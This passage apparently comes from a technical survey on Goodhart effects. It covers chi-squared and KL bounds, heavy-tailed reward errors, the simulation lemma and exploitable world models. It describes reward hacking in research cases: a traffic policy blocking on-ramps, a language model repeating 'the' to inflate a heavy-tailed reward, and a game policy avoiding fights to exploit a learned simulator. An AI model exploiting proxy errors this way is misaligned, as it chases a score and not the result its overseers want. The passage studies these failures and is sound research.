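The chi-squared divergence can also show when a higher score guarantees a better true result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, and a proxy reward that has correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions this policy visits. In one example, a simulation in which self-driving cars regulate traffic, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times under normal driving. But a policy that maximizes average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

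Let G_U be a new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and G_V its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Their theorem is

G_V ≥ [G_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

The proof uses the same inequality as the limit on the overestimate. We first rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy reward minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy, so its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

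At a given divergence, G_U can be at most √χ². The theorem guarantees a true improvement only if G_U exceeds a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 44% for a correlation of 0.9 and 87% for a correlation of 0.5. But for every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the theorem gives no policy a positive lower limit.

The divergence in the theorem compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, known as the occupancy measure. It is infinite if the new policy visits any combination that the base policy never visits. Developers who train chatbots from human feedback commonly penalize a different quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, which is the average of log(Q/D) under Q. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible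 penalties on action probabilities can give a similar guarantee when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. In their simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

KL divergence is also less sensitive to rare cases than chi-squared divergence. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its visits to a case that has a probability of one in a million under D, and the model's error is 100 in that case and zero elsewhere. The mean error rises from 0.0001 to 1. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and limits the mean error to 1.0. A small KL divergence can limit the mean error only with a further assumption about the tails of the error distribution.

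Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five simulated tasks, with the following median true rewards (higher is better, and traffic and glucose are in thousands):

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
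| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Maximizing the proxy alone was worse than the base policy in every task. The results support comparing occupancy more strongly than they support choosing chi-squared over KL. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24, and the chatbot scores differ by less than the spread between training runs. For each type of penalty, the figures use the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. The policies trained in the same simulators that supplied their true rewards, so the experiments test errors in the reward but not errors in predicting what an action will do.

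## Checking whether the errors have heavy tails

The chi-squared limit is often far too high, because it has to hold for every distribution of errors. A developer who knows how quickly large errors become rare can use a lower limit, or may discover that a wider search would make the choice worse.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of the distribution of an error X is the probability P(X > x) for large x. The tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise it is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws, such as P(X > x) = x⁻², have heavy tails.

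In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. If the probability of exceeding x instead falls as x⁻², 64% of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 98% of the values above 100 are also above 101. In an illustration from *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a normal distribution span less than 10, while 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed one include values around 400.

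### How stronger selection affects the true value

Suppose V and X are independent and normal, both with mean zero. Then

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction is the slope of the regression of V on U, which is Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Because V and X are independent, Cov(V, U) equals Var(V). If V has a standard deviation of 1 and X has a standard deviation of 2, the slope is 1/(1 + 4), or 1/5. A plan with a score of 10 is then worth 2 on average, and a plan with a score of 20 is worth 4, so a harder search still finds better plans even though most of the score is error.

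Heavy tails can change this, as Kwa and Thomas (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) In a normal distribution, each further unit from the mean reduces the density by a larger factor than the one before, so a high total most likely combines a moderate V with a moderate X. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and the total is 10, the density at 5 + 5 is about 70 billion times the density at 10 + 0. If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, each further unit reduces the density by a smaller factor than the one before. For a total of 100, the density at 100 + 0 is then about 60 times the density at 50 + 50. A high score therefore most likely comes almost entirely from one part, and if the error has the heavier tail, that part is usually the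 error.

### When the error takes over completely

Kwa and Thomas prove that selection can stop helping altogether. Their theorem has three conditions:

- X is independent of V, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does: P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2. A large sum therefore nearly always contains one large error.
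- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor: t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as the threshold t rises. A plan with an extremely high score is then worth no more, on average, than a plan picked at random.

The proof writes E[V | U ≥ t] as an average over the possible values v of V, weighting each by its original probability times P(X > t − v). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, divide these values into four regions:

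1. Very negative values of V were rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
2. For ordinary values of V, the weight barely changes with v because the tail of X is so flat. With the tail x⁻² and a threshold of 100, the weight at v = 4 is only 17% higher than at v = −4. Within this region, V keeps almost its original distribution.
3. In the middle region, V and X both contribute a substantial part of the score. The subexponential condition makes this combination too rare to matter.
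4. In the top region, V nearly reaches the threshold without help from the error. These cases are rare, but each adds about t to the average, so V's tail has to be lighter by more than a factor of t.

Only the ordinary values still count in the limit, and their average is E[V].

A second theorem covers very light tails, where P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t increases. Normal errors meet this condition. If V is also independent of X and has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

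Suppose the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error X satisfies P(X > x) = x⁻² for x above 1. Among 10,000 plans, on average one has an error above 100 and one has a true value above 3.7. The second-largest error is typically about 70% of the largest, so the gap between them is usually far wider than the range of true values among the plans. The plan with the largest error therefore usually wins. The table compares the winner's average true value with what it would be under normal errors.

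| Candidates N | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Error with tail x⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With the heavy tail, a search over ten plans finds a better one than a search over a million.

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 65,536 candidates. In most cases, the true value V had twice the standard deviation of the error X, so the correlation between score and true value was about 0.9. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose at first but in five of six cases began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates. Selection never helped noticeably when the errors came from a Lévy distribution, which has an even heavier tail.

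Often V has an upper limit, for example when an answer is either right or wrong. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chosen answer's expected value in this case, assuming errors are independent of V. With normal errors, the expected value climbs toward the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of a random pick. Laplace errors, whose tail is exactly exponential, lie on the boundary between these two cases, and the expected value levels off. If half of the answers are right and the error's scale equals the gap between a right and a wrong answer, the chosen answer is right at most 73% of the time.

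The decline may not appear until the search is large. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer means a heavier tail) always produced a peak and then a decline. With 30 degrees of freedom there was no decline, although the theory predicts one in a large enough search.

### A lower limit for light tails

Light tails also give a better limit on the overestimate, using the KL divergence. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if E_D[e^(λX)] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ meet this condition. For any positive λ, a standard inequality by Donsker and Varadhan gives

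λ · E_Q[X] ≤ KL(Q, D) + ln E_D[e^(λX)] ≤ KL(Q, D) + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 KL)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives

E_Q[X] ≤ σ√(2 KL(Q, D)).

For the best of N draws from D, let u be the share of D that scores below the winner. If no scores tie, u has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

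For 1,000 candidates this is 5.91, so the limit is 3.44σ. This limit is close to the exact 3.24σ for equally good plans and far below the chi-squared limit of 22σ. The KL limit also applies to any other search or trained policy whose divergence from D the developer can calculate. It does not require X to be independent of V.

The derivation fails for heavy tails because E_D[e^(λX)] is infinite for every positive λ. No other proof could establish the limit, because Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed D there are distributions with an arbitrarily large mean error and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from D. They construct one by raising the total probability of errors above some level t to c/t, which increases the mean by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy.

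If the probability of an error above x is x⁻², for instance, errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 200 to the mean error, at a KL divergence of 0.13. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.01% also adds about 200, at a divergence of only 0.0017. For sub-Gaussian errors with σ = 1, the mean error could be at most 0.06 at a divergence of 0.0017.

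This result matters for chatbots trained with a KL penalty. It proves that some policies combine a small divergence with an enormous mean error, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested whether it would by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to the reward of a small language model. Training adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target, but the model still ended up writing long strings of "the", and its reward passed a billion. The researchers note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

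Replacing KL with a different divergence can help when tails are moderately heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the Rényi divergence of order above 1, which at order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²). At any fixed value of this divergence, the expected reward stays finite if the tail is sub-Weibull, meaning it falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to scaling. Some heavy tails meet this condition, but power laws such as x⁻² do not.

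### Estimating a tail from samples

To estimate the tail of the error, a tester needs cases with both a score and a true value. The tester can get a first impression by plotting the logarithm of the share of errors above x against x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail bends downward, and a heavy tail flattens out.

The Hill estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is. It averages ln(X_i/X_(k+1)) over the k largest errors X_i, where X_(k+1) is the next largest error. For a tail of x^(−α), the result approaches 1/α, with a standard error of about 1/(α√k). The estimate is noisy if k is small, but a large k includes ordinary errors that contain no information about the tail. Some rules choose k automatically. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) compares three of them on samples of 10,000 and finds that the rule that works best on well-behaved distributions has no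 finite-sample guarantees.

Another method, called peaks over threshold, uses only the amounts y by which errors exceed a high threshold. It fits the formula

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail (0.5 for x⁻²), zero means roughly exponential decay, and a negative ξ means that the errors have an upper limit. An estimate near zero does not quite prove that the tail is light, because lognormal errors also have ξ = 0 in the limit.

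Zhou (2026) shows in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that these estimates easily mislead. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n values above the threshold, so with 100 such values the uncertainty is at least ±0.2 when ξ is near zero. Distinguishing two tails whose values of ξ differ by 0.1 takes about 1,570 values above the threshold in each sample, which means about 31,400 cases per sample if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

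Zhou tested language models with a classifier that rates the toxicity of their output. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the formula passed a test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The high values of ξ were also false, because the classifier's output is a probability and the most toxic texts clustered just below its limit of 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no limit, the estimates for all four models were between −0.18 and 0. Zhou recommends checking the sample size, the fit and whether ξ stays the same at nearby thresholds before claiming anything about a tail.

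Even a careful estimate provides little information about errors larger than any in the sample. Suppose one error in 1,000 exceeds 3.1. If the tail is normal with a standard deviation of 1, one in a million exceeds 4.8, but if the probability of an error exceeding x falls as x⁻² beyond 3.1, one in a million exceeds 98. A thousand test cases contain about one error above 3.1, which is not enough to tell the two tails apart.

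Large errors may also come from a separate fault that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough for a larger search to encounter. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that changing the outcomes in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on the best of N until N is around 1/δ. A pool of test cases therefore cannot guarantee that a search larger than the pool will keep improving.

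Forecasts for larger searches therefore depend on an assumption about the tail's shape. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), for example, assumes a normal tail to predict the top score of a large search from the highest scores in a small sample.

### What measurements have found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Reward models are networks trained to score text as human raters would. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 responses from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot responses were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the evidence was ambiguous on whether the tail was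 heavy in the strict sense. An adversarial search for high-scoring inputs found no rewards large enough for the low-KL failure.

These 2024 results concern small, early reward models, and they describe the scores U, not the errors X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X, because if X were heavy-tailed, another heavy tail would have to cancel it.

More recently, Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) applied a version of the Hill estimator to the rewards of 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Rewards bounded this way cannot reach the enormous values that the theorems require. They also warn that the estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

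All these studies measured scores given to text. A world model can also be wrong about an action's effects, and the tail of a text scorer's rewards is no evidence about the tail of those errors.

### Errors that depend on the true value

The main objection to the theorems about E[V | U ≥ t] is that they assume a plan's error is unrelated to its true value. Kwa and Thomas themselves call this a strong assumption that real problems violate. They expect more complicated plans to vary more in true value and to be harder to evaluate, so their errors vary more too. The relationship can also be favourable. For example, a formal proof may be very valuable and still easy to check.

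If the errors are independent, selection is on average never worse than a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to their post, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, requiring U ≥ t means requiring V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values of V cannot lower its mean.

If the error depends on a plan's true value V, even normal errors can make selection worse than random. Suppose half of the plans are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). Each plan's score is right on average, but the error has a standard deviation of 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones.

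| Minimum score | Share of good plans among those selected |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.02% |

Mild selection helps, but very high scores come almost entirely from bad plans because their errors vary more. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal and V is bounded, then as the search grows, the winner's expected value approaches whichever value of V has the noisiest scores.

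Smaller errors can also make the outcome worse. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a plan's true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every plan had such an error, a score of 20 would imply an average true value of 4. But because plans worth more than 1 are scored exactly, a score of 20 almost certainly belongs to a plan worth at most 1. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the plans above it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the plans with errors, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. Their point still holds, since the average would grow without limit if the errors were independent of V.

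*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly concludes that the harm from training on human preferences depends on how the error in the reward varies with true quality. In one example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive before training.

Kwa and colleagues reply that their result about KL divergence and heavy tails does not need independence. They accept that dependence probably explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, since independent light-tailed errors would not cause this. They also say that the theorems that do assume independence become false if the assumption is weakened in the obvious ways. In their 2023 post, Kwa and Thomas advised anyone who selects strongly on an imperfect score to have a reason to expect light-tailed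 errors, a reason why training differs from selecting high scores, or an argument that dependence helps. The examples above show that a reason to expect light-tailed errors is not enough without some knowledge of how the errors relate to true value.

Gui and colleagues measured this relationship directly, using 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 responses per prompt. They compared the share of correct answers in the top-scoring eighth of responses with the share overall. The top eighth had a lower share of correct answers in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all of them on a set of Python programming problems. For InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. For Starling-7B, apparently the model whose scores had looked approximately normal in 2024, the drop was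 16.5 points.

The spread of the highest scores did not predict well where a smaller search would do better. The comparison of correct answers in the top eighth did, and so did a reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers. A developer therefore cannot tell from the shape of the score distribution whether a wider search is making choices worse, and needs true values for the highest-scoring candidates to find out.

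## Allowing for errors that build up over long plans

The calculations so far treat a plan as a single action with a single error. Most plans have many steps, and a world model predicts each step from its own prediction of the one before. An early mistake therefore affects all the later predictions.

### Policies and the effective horizon

In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of such problems, a policy picks an action in each state. The action and the state determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward for that step, which we take to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

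Discounting by a factor γ has the same effect as stopping the process with probability 1 − γ after each step. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and this number is the effective horizon H. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. H is also the highest value a policy can have, because earning the maximum reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

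### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in a policy's value when the model's error at each step is small. The error at a step is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If a machine breaks down with probability 1% at each step and the model leaves breakdowns out, δ is 0.01.

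Let V(π) be the true value of policy π and U(π) its value according to the model. If the model's rewards are correct, the lemma gives

|U(π) − V(π)| ≤ δH(H − 1)

for every policy. If the rewards are also wrong by up to r per step, the limit rises by rH. The horizon enters twice because a mistake can occur at any of about H steps, and each mistake can spoil up to H steps' worth of later reward.

This limit counts some damage more than once. After the predicted state has diverged from the real one, a second divergence can't spoil the same rewards again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove the double counting by tracking the overlap, which is the probability that the predicted and true distributions of states have in common. The overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after t steps it is at least (1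 − δ)^t. For δ = 0.01, that is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The expected rewards at step t differ by at most the missing share, so

|U(π) − V(π)| ≤ Σ γ^t [1 − (1 − δ)^t] = H − H/(1 + (H − 1)δ).

The table compares the two limits for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon H | Original limit | Tight limit | Tight limit as a share of the highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
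| 100 | 99 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

Suppose the machine in the example earns 1 per step while it works and nothing after it breaks down. With a horizon of 100, the model predicts a value of 100, but the true value is about 50. This error exactly equals the tight limit, so no general limit based only on δ and H can be lower.

The corresponding limit for an undiscounted plan of n steps is n − [1 − (1 − δ)^n]/δ. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.44 for 10 steps and 37 for 100.

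The lemma also limits the loss to twice its limit on the error, because the loss is at most the difference between the errors for the chosen policy and the best one. Lobel and Parr also show this.

### Why a test cannot supply the error term

The lemma requires δ to bound the model's error in every state and for every action, including those that never occur in the data. A held-out test estimates only the average error. If the model is completely wrong about a single state-action pair, δ is 1, however small that average is. The tight limit is then H − 1, which allows everything after the first step to be wrong. Safety proofs that add up a per-step error often need the same kind of maximum.

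Total variation is also a poor measure for many models of continuous quantities. If the world and the model are both deterministic, and the model misplaces a robot's hand by a thousandth of a millimetre, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap at all and δ is 1. But an error of that size may not affect the value of any plan. (Training for value equivalence uses this fact by asking a model to get values right instead of every detail.)

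Lobel and Parr point to work by Asadi and colleagues on the errors of models whose predictions change smoothly with the state. A simple version measures the distance between the predicted and the true state. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most d, and the real dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most K per step. After t steps, the error is at most

d(1 + K + K² + … + K^(t−1)).

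After 20 steps, this is about 9d for K = 0.9, 20d for K = 1 and 187d for K = 1.2. A model can therefore support much longer plans for a system that damps disturbances than for one that amplifies them, although d is again a maximum.

An average is enough if it is taken over the right cases. For a given policy, let δ_Q be the average per-step error over the states and actions that this policy really visits, with later steps discounted. Then

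|U(π) − V(π)| ≤ δ_Q · H(H − 1).

To see why, we can switch from the model to reality one step at a time. Each switch changes the value by at most H times the error at that step, because no later state has a value above H. δ_Q is the average error under the selected distribution Q. As before, if the policy visits each state-action pair at most w times as often as the test data do, δ_Q is at most w times the average test error.

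Long plans can make w very large. Suppose the recorded controller chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first one. Taking that action ten times in a row is 1,024 times as likely under the new policy as in the data, and taking it 20 times in a row is about a million times as likely. If a certain state can be reached only by taking it 20 times in a row, the new policy reaches that state about a million times as often as the recorded controller did.

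### Policies ranked in the wrong order

These errors affect the choice only if they change how the model ranks the policies. In the terms of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

V(π) > V(π′) but U(π′) > U(π).

The paper's main theorem is about problems with finitely many states and actions. In these problems, a model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless all the policies have equal value, either in the model or in reality, or the model and reality rank all the policies alike. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it slightly. The theorem therefore applies to the set of all policies but not to a list of 1,000 policies.

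The reason lies in the gradients of U and V, which give the direction in which a small change to the policy's probabilities raises each of them fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. The true value rises by 1 per unit of the first and doesn't depend on the second. The model's score rises by 1 per unit of the first and 0.1 per unit of the second. If we raise the second probability by 0.01 and lower the first by 0.0005, the true value falls by 0.0005, while the model's score rises by 0.0005. The model therefore ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order.

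A similar step exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point the same way throughout an open subset, the ranking of all policies must be the same under the model as in reality. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space.

The theorem also applies to the set of policies whose value is within some positive margin of the best, so wrong rankings are not limited to bad policies that no search would return. Value changes continuously with the probabilities, so a policy well inside the margin stays inside after a small enough change, and the set therefore contains an open subset. The theorem also applies to the set of policies that are almost deterministic.

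Restricting the search to near-optimal policies still limits the loss if "near-optimal" refers to the policies' true performance. If two policies are both truly within 0.1 of the best, choosing the worse one loses at most 0.1. If they are within 0.1 of the best only by the model's scores, the theorem and the restriction together do not limit the loss.

The theorem doesn't cover a search over a fixed list of policies. One of the paper's examples has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, one in a single state, and one in neither. Every model of the transitions ranks these three in the same order. The paper leaves open what conditions would, in general, allow a model to differ from reality without reversing the order of any two policies on a finite list.

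### The safe horizon

A model with a per-step error of one in a billion still counts as exploitable if it ranks two policies of almost equal value in the wrong order. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance ε, measured in units of the highest reward for one step. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

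For such a pair, the errors in the two values must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If the tight simulation lemma keeps every error at or below ε, no such pair exists. Setting the lemma's limit equal to ε and solving for H gives the safe horizon:

H_safe = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the per-step error. An error of 0.001 gives about 32.6 steps, and an error of 0.01 gives 11. The paper also gives a simpler rule, which is that any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe. Under this rule, doubling the horizon requires a quarter of the per-step error.

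| Largest per-step error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Square-root rule, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10% of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 100 | 1,112 |

The last column follows from the same lemma. As the horizon grows, the highest possible value grows too, so a fixed tolerance becomes a smaller share of it. If the acceptable error is instead a fixed share c of that value, the horizon can be as long as H = 1 + c/((1 − c)δ), which is roughly proportional to 1/δ. Which column applies depends on the decision. A limit on the total number of accidents is a fixed tolerance, while a revenue forecast may only need to be right within 10%.

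Within the safe horizon, the model doesn't overestimate any policy's value by more than ε. It may still rate two policies as equal when their true values differ by more than ε, so the loss can exceed ε, but it can't exceed 2ε.

Beyond the safe horizon there is no guarantee, but the model may still rank policies well, because the formula is set by the worst model with a given δ and other models with the same δ can do far less harm. In the paper's worst case, one action keeps the system in a rewarding state, the other has a probability δ of leading permanently to a worthless state, and the model confuses the two actions. The paper also compares the formula's limits with the actual reversals in some three-state examples with a horizon of 10. In one, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. In another, δ was 0.64 and the largest reversal was 4.35, against a limit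 of 8.52. A third model, with a δ of 0.14, reversed no pair of policies, although the limit was 5.58.

### Policies trained in learned simulators

The theorem proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the difference in value is large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare misrankings are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. Experiments are needed to show whether searches run into large ones.

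In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a game and saw it exploit the model's errors. They countered this by making the simulated game noisier. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that planned with a learned video predictor. The planner could exploit inaccuracies in the predictor and in the reward, which made the robots' performance inconsistent.

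*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes the most detailed recent case, a battle game between two teams of five heroes. A learned model simulated all 206 units in the game, and a policy trained only in this simulation, in episodes of 1,400 steps. After every update, the policy played 60 real games on the stronger side. In two runs, it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins and then collapsed to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The two runs needed nine resets in total. Smaller updates didn't increase the number of updates before a collapse.

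Kieto found no clear warning in anything measured inside the simulation. During a collapse, simulated reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, and no other internal measure correlated more strongly than 0.37 in either direction. Real kills and deaths fell together with real wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid fights. The simulation gave too much experience for safe play, and the reward penalized deaths, so avoiding fights scored well there.

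The same experiment shows how much a model's error can depend on who played the test games. The model predicted the right rate of tower falls on the kind of games in its training data, but on 100 new games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. After 200 steps, its predictions of the heroes' and towers' health were worse than predicting no change.

Kieto then retrained the model continually on the policy's own games, removed the death penalty and kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games so far. The final policy won 70% of 600 real games from the stronger side (no policy tested, including the opponent's own, won any from the weaker side). This result is evidence against treating the safe horizon as a limit on what can work. Under the simulation lemma, guaranteeing an error of at most one step's reward over 1,400 steps would require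 a per-step error of about one in a million. The model was far less accurate than that. It reproduced only 17% of real stuns, and heroes died 2.4 times as often in real games as in the model. The policy fought badly and won mainly by taking towers, which the model simulated well. The result comes from one author and one game.

Robot policies trained in video models show similar problems. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the model shows a grasp succeeding, but the same actions fail in reality, so training rewards a failed grasp. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a model that stays fixed while the policy trains fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits.

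Jiang and colleagues compared training methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks that stood in for the real world. The policies had already learned from one demonstration per task, and each method could use 2,500 trajectories from LIBERO. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training method | Object tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration only | 36.4 | 13.8 |
| Further training in the real environment | 45.2 | 14.6 |
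| WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model | 65.4 | 13.8 |
| WoVR | 80.8 | 35.8 |

WMPO helped a lot on the object tasks but not on the long ones, which is consistent with errors building up. But training in the real environment barely helped on the long tasks either, so the model's errors may not be the only reason. WoVR differs from WMPO in several ways. It starts some simulated episodes near the critical moments of a task, so that the model has fewer steps to predict, and it updates the model once with trajectories from the improved policy. Comparing the two methods doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

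When WoVR's model generated videos four times as long, 512 frames instead of 128, a standard measure of visual difference roughly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.091. This is slower than the quadratic growth that the simulation lemma allows for errors in value. However, the measure covers only how the images look on recorded actions, and a small visual error can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

### Where predicted and real results agree

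Some world models predict real success rates well. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two robot policies on each of three tasks, with 120 trials in the model and 120 on the real robot for each combination. Across the six combinations, success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97, though with only six points the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 0.74. For *PlayWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.88 across policies with different designs, training data and tasks, while other world models in the comparison showed large discrepancies.

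These correlations support using such models to compare existing policies, but they are weaker evidence about policies that a search has optimized against the model. The *WoVR+* comparison took place before any training in the model, so the policies could not have adapted to its errors. Kieto's model was also accurate on the games it had learned from. A correlation does not reveal an overestimate that all the policies share.

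*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) examines a system that optimizes against its model and reports little sign of exploitation. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which one motor swings up a two-link pendulum. They used three training runs, with ten test episodes each, and describe the differences as "quite small". They suggest that the planning horizon of 15 steps was short enough, and that replanning after every step helped correct errors. Replanning replaces the predicted state with the real one, so state errors can build up only within one plan, but it does not correct a mistake that the model repeats in every plan.

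The planner also searched very little. It took five candidates from a trained policy and improved each with a single gradient step. This required 75 evaluations of the model per decision, compared with 120,000 for an older planner in the same comparison. A search that stays so close to an existing policy has few chances to find large errors in the model.

Spieler and Behnke warn that their models of other tasks may be less accurate. On Dog Run, where each action consists of 38 numbers instead of one, they found that a different world model, TD-MPC2, estimated future reward too high early in training and too low at the end. In tests of a related model on the same task, episodes with larger errors in these estimates tended to earn lower returns. Longer planning horizons and more rounds of optimization also reduced performance on some tasks, possibly because plans then extended further ahead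 than the model had learned to predict.

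## Using adversarial examples to see how near the large errors are

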